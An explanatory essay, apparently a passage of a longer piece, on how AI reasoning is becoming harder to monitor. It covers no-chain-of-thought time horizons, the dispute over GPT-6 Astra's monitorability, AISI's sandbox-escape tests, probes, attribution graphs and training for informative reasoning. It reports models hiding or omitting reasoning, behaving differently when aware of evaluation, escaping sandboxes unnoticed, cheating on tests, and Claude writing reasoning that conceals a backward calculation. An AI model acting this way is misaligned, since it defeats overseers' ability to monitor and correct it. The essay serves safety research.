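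### How much models can solve without writing

In *Think Fast* (2026), Gould, Ward and colleagues tested models on over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, which the models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. They express the result as a 50% time horizon, the time a person typically takes on tasks that the model gets right half the time. According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

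AISI's December 2026 figures suggest a much bigger jump. According to the Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. For the models AISI had tested before, the figure was at most about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of problem difficulty, not of how long the models took.

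Other measurements support a large jump, though 40 minutes may be somewhat high. AISI estimated 30 minutes when Astra came out in September. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes AISI's warnings that testing time was limited and that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which could inflate the figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a separate test on 37 of the *Think Fast* benchmarks. Astra answered 77% of the competition mathematics questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. The 95% interval for Astra's horizon on these questions was 17 to 41 minutes.

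Across all subjects, the post puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. *Think Fast* had predicted a 30-minute horizon only by the end of the decade. The new estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, leaving too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to 19. These estimates are for tasks that Astra fails half of the time, and for an 80% success rate the horizon was only about a minute and a half.

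Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole jump. Astra also followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error on a test where GPT-5.5 scored 63%. On a similar task, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane could change the intermediate names that their models wrote down, which isn't possible with Astra because its answers don't include them.

Even written text may contain no reasoning. In the same tests, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after a competition problem raised Astra's accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain nothing about the problem, but each extra token gives the model another position at which to compute. An analyst who deleted the numbers would learn that they influenced the answer, but not how.

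### The dispute over Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra controlled its reasoning successfully 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*).

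People disagree about why Astra became harder to monitor. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, describes a report in The Information that a new technique had improved Astra's performance and may have made its thoughts less transparent. OpenAI disputed the report. The technique was recurrent depth, and according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra uses only a small amount of it. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher and the first author of the 2025 paper on monitorability, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to the architecture or direct training pressure on the reasoning.

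The post argues that greater capability can't be the only cause of the decline, which was steeper than the earlier trend and which apparently nobody had predicted. OpenAI had also reported in March that reinforcement learning makes models worse at controlling their reasoning, yet Astra's control increased during training. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, is more worried about what comes next. Forkast reports that he warned that scaling up this kind of opaque recurrence could totally destroy monitorability.

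Shlegeris's warning is compatible with OpenAI's account, since looping may do little harm in small amounts and great harm in large ones. Outsiders can't measure how much looping contributed to Astra's decline, because they would need a second version of the model trained the same way without the loop. An OpenAI study from November 2026 linked more reasoning without text to better base models (models before specialised training) and also to some architectures, so both sides may be partly right. The cause matters because a developer can choose not to use loops but is unlikely to choose to build a worse base model.

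OpenAI and its critics also disagree about how much monitoring can still catch. OpenAI based its findings largely on tests in which it told Astra to evade monitors, and it found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. It concludes that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model can write down the innocent parts of a plan and leave out the rest, much as a revolutionary could note train times in a notebook that the secret police will read.

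The objection is sound, since the thyroid experiment showed that necessary reasoning can still leave out an influence. The objection also applies to attribution. The train times would get a high score because the plan depends on them, but the purpose of the journey would get no score.

Mills reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. According to The Stack, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described Astra's raw reasoning as "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret" but thought it was too early to call this a trend.

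### Wider evidence from the UK

Three months later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) described a decline that is not limited to Astra. Recent models solved harder problems without written steps than earlier ones did, and were better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to. They still had difficulty keeping the topic out over tens of thousands of words. The test measured the models' ability to do this, and 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use.

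When the written reasoning is uninformative, a monitor can watch the model's actions instead, but AISI found weaknesses there too. It tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that needed the most complex actions.

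### Changing the prompt still works

The bank's auditor can still change the district, rerun the model many times and count the refusals. This test measures the district's total effect wherever the reasoning takes place. The result is even simpler to interpret when the model writes no reasoning, because no text comes between the prompt and the answer, so the direct and total effects are the same. Methods that trace an answer through the model's layers also no longer have to trace it through thousands of reasoning tokens, although in a looped model they would have to cover every round of the loop.

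The auditor can no longer explain how the district had its effect. If the model in the résumé experiment had answered immediately, an employer could still have found the same gap in interview rates between names, but would have had no remarks about seniority to act on.

Suppose a model's only written reasoning is "The margin is too thin," and replacing that sentence doesn't change the answer. The sentence may have been unnecessary, or the commitment point may have come before the text, meaning the model had already settled on its answer when it began writing. Resampling can't distinguish these cases because it gives the sentence the same low score in both.

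Reruns are also reliable only if the model treats the edited prompts as it would treat real ones. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. A model that recognises an audit might treat Eastfield residents more fairly than usual, and the less it writes, the harder it is to tell whether it has noticed. Past applications with only the district changed are probably harder to recognise as tests than invented ones.

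### Reading importance from activations

Analysts who can see inside the model have two further options. One is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes text. Nikankin and colleagues used a probe to sort important steps from removable ones, averaging the activations over the tokens of each step and combining all the layers. The probe was much more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the steps from the text.

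The probe uses only the step and what came before it, so it can identify a step as important before the model writes anything that builds on it. No single layer matched its accuracy. Text features such as the step's length, position and amount of arithmetic did much worse, even in combination.

The comparison with Gemini exaggerates the advantage of looking inside the model, because the researchers trained the probe on labelled steps but gave Gemini only instructions. ModernBERT, a small language model they trained to classify the steps from their text, also beat Gemini but did worse than the probe. The researchers also left out steps that their procedure classed as neither clearly important nor clearly removable, which probably made the task easier.

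It is also unclear which model's reasoning the probe detects. When Nikankin and colleagues ran one model's reasoning through a second model, probes on the second model's activations worked just as well. They see this as a sign that importance is a fairly universal concept. But it could also mean that the probe detects which steps a problem requires, which any capable model can work out, rather than what the first model relied on internally. An attempt to interpret the probe's weights found nothing, so the probe can be used to flag important steps but not to explain why they matter.

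The researchers tested only mathematics problems that the models had solved correctly and usually could not solve without reasoning. A more basic limit is that this probe classifies written steps, so it can't analyze unwritten reasoning. Other probes can look for specific content, as Boppana and colleagues did when they predicted a model's answer from its internal values. The bank could train one to look for the district, but finding that information wouldn't prove that it affected the decision.

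### Tracing the steps inside one pass

The other option is to look for the unwritten steps themselves. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method called attribution graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method replaces parts of the network with a substitute trained to imitate them. The substitute uses features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. The graph for one output token shows which features were active and how strongly each one influenced the others and the output.

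When Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it wrote "Austin" without mentioning Texas. The graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so they had in effect edited a reasoning step that the model never wrote down.

In a second example, Claude's written reasoning hid the real order of its steps. The researchers asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and the prompt included a remark that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and got 4. According to the graph, Claude got the 0.8 by working out what number, multiplied by 5, would give the user's answer. On an easier problem that used the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that Claude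 did compute the root.

A reader who saw only the text would have thought that the cosine led to the 4. Changing the user's suggestion and rerunning the model could show that the suggestion influenced the answer, but the graph also shows that it did so through a backward calculation.

The graphs have serious limits, though. They describe the substitute network, which doesn't reproduce everything the original does, so researchers have to confirm their findings by changing features in the original model. They also take the attention weights as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for prompts of a few dozen words, a person needed several hours to understand a graph. Each graph explains one token, so a long agent run would need very many graphs. In a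 looped model, each graph would also have to include every round.

### Training models to write informative reasoning

Developers could also try to keep the reasoning in the text. Anwar and colleagues propose two ways to train for this in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. One rewards the model when a monitor that reads its reasoning judges its output correctly, which requires labelled examples. The other needs no labels. It rewards the model for increasing the quantity that must be above zero for monitoring to help, which is how much the reasoning ($Z$) adds to the prompt ($X$) in predicting the output ($O$):

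$$I(Z; O \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p(O \mid X, Z)}{p(O \mid X)}\right]$$

Suppose someone who has read only the loan application would give "Decline" a probability of 60%. If reading the reasoning raises this to 95%, the reasoning contributes ln(0.95/0.60), or about 0.46. Empty phrases that leave the probability at 60% contribute nothing.

Anwar and colleagues tested both methods in several environments, including programming tasks where a model can cheat on the tests. Both methods made monitors substantially more accurate and kept the reasoning from degenerating when training penalised what the monitor caught, even though one would expect that penalty to make a model stop mentioning its cheating.

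But reasoning can predict an output without explaining it. "The margin is too thin, so the bank should refuse" makes a refusal almost certain, and would earn the reward even if the district had led the model to write it. A model could also reach its decision without writing, then write a summary that predicts it perfectly. Changing the steps in that summary might not change the answer, so step-level attribution would still show no effect.

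These methods also put training pressure on the reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues warn can make it less faithful. *Astra is hard to monitor* cites a passage from OpenAI's system card saying that the company is looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without teaching models to hide things. To test whether such training works, a developer would have to plant influences not used in the training and check whether the model discloses them. The developer should also measure how much the model can still solve without writing, because a model with better reasoning text can still work things out outside it.
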